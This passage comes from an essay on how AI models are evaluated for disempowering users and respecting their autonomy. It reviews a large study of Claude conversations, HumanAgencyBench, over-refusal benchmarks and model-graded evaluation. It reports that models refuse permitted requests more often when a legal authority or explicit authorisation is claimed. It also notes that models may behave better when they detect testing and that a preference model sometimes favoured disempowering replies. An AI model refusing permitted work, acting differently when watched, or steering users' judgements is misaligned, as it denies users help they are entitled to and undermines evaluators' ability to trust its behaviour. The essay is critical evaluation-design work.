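Simulated messages can't show how often problems arise in real use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that might distort users' beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgements with the model's, or lead them to hand over decisions and actions that ought to express their own values. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each of these three effects.

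Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 cases. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis.

The rates were much higher for personal subjects. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with about 5 per cent on health and under 1 per cent on software. Some users asked what to write to a partner, sent the model's text word for word and came back for the next message. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The decisions were theirs to make and nobody had stopped them, but the choices were not fully their own because they had let the model judge what to say as well as write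 it.

Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to others, so a developer can't rely on user approval to find them. They also found that a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply.

The study mostly measures potential, because a transcript seldom shows what someone values or did next. Clear signs that a user had acted on distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations. This is probably an undercount, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may not return to say so. The study could also overstate the problem in some cases, since a shy person who asks for help with every message may be doing what he wants.

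The check on the grader was fairly weak. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels. A grader that rated everything "mild" would also be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

### Who bears the risk

None of these benchmarks and studies holds a request constant while changing only who bears the risk. HumanAgencyBench rewards a model for leaving a decision to the user, regardless of who the decision affects. Sharma and colleagues excluded conversations in which users showed malicious intent and graded the rest on what might happen to the user. Over-refusal tests sort requests into harmful and benign, but a request for help with a solo winter climb fits neither category, because the climb is dangerous but still the climber's own business. OpenAI's tests for teenagers change the standard according to who the user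 is, not who bears the risk. A model could do well on all of these tests and still answer a parent who wants to stop a child's medicine as if the parent were the patient.

An evaluator could hold the danger constant, say at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, and vary who faces it. The same trip might endanger the user alone, a partner who knows the risk, a partner who doesn't, or a ten-year-old. The model should treat the first two cases alike and be more cautious with the other two, whereas a model that responds only to danger would treat all four alike. A second set of cases could fix the person and vary the danger, to check that the model isn't as cautious about a child trying a climbing wall for the first time as it is about a child crossing an avalanche slope.

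### How tests mislead

If every dangerous example in a test contains the word "child" or "goodbye", a model can score well by reacting to the word, so some harmless examples need the same words and some dangerous ones need none of them. Grading by keyword can also give wrong results. OR-Bench's original detector looked for refusals only in English, so *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* had to compile French and German keyword lists from replies in those languages. A keyword detector would also tend to miss a reply that changes the subject instead of refusing.

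The same researchers report that a model refused more often when told that the request came from a legal authority, and they cite a cybersecurity study that found the same for explicit authorisation. Claims of consent might have a similar effect, and one more matched pair would show whether they do. If a climber who writes "I know the risks and accept them" gets less help than one who leaves that out, the model treats evidence that the choice is voluntary as a warning sign.

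Most of these evaluations use models to grade other models, which is cheap, but a grader can pass errors it would make itself. Sharma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to grade Claude's conversations, and Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to play the users in its long conversations. *HumanAgencyBench* used two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 to write the messages and o3 to grade the replies, and also tested both. To check for favouritism, Sturgeon and colleagues repeated most of the grading with three other models, two of them from other companies, and the rankings hardly changed.

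That is good evidence that o3 didn't favour its own family, but weaker evidence that the graders were right, because models trained on similar text may share a bias, such as the idea that solo climbers are reckless. Sturgeon and colleagues also had 468 people assess 900 replies. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, o3 scored 0.58 against the average human rating, while individual people scored 0.32 against the average of the others. o3's ratings were therefore closer to typical opinion than most people's were. But the raters were paid online workers with no special knowledge, and Mill distrusted typical opinion about unusual lives. An evaluator should first test the grader on matched pairs with expert labels, and should use at least two graders from different companies.

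A model may also behave better when it can tell it is being tested. OpenAI lists this as a limitation of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra. Matched pairs are easy to recognise side by side, so an evaluator should send the two versions in separate conversations and write them the way people type.

A translated test keeps the assumptions of the people who labelled it. Sturgeon and colleagues used only English messages. Anthropic tests in seven languages but applies one usage policy to all of them. OpenAI makes a better start by drawing on a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries, but a single average of their ratings could still hide a split between regions. In the Los Angeles survey of older people, European Americans were more than twice as likely as Korean Americans to think the patient should decide about life support. A panel drawn from either group would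 have marked many of the other's preferred replies as errors. An evaluator can recruit labellers from several cultures and publish each group's labels separately, so developers can see which of a model's apparent errors depend on who labelled the test.
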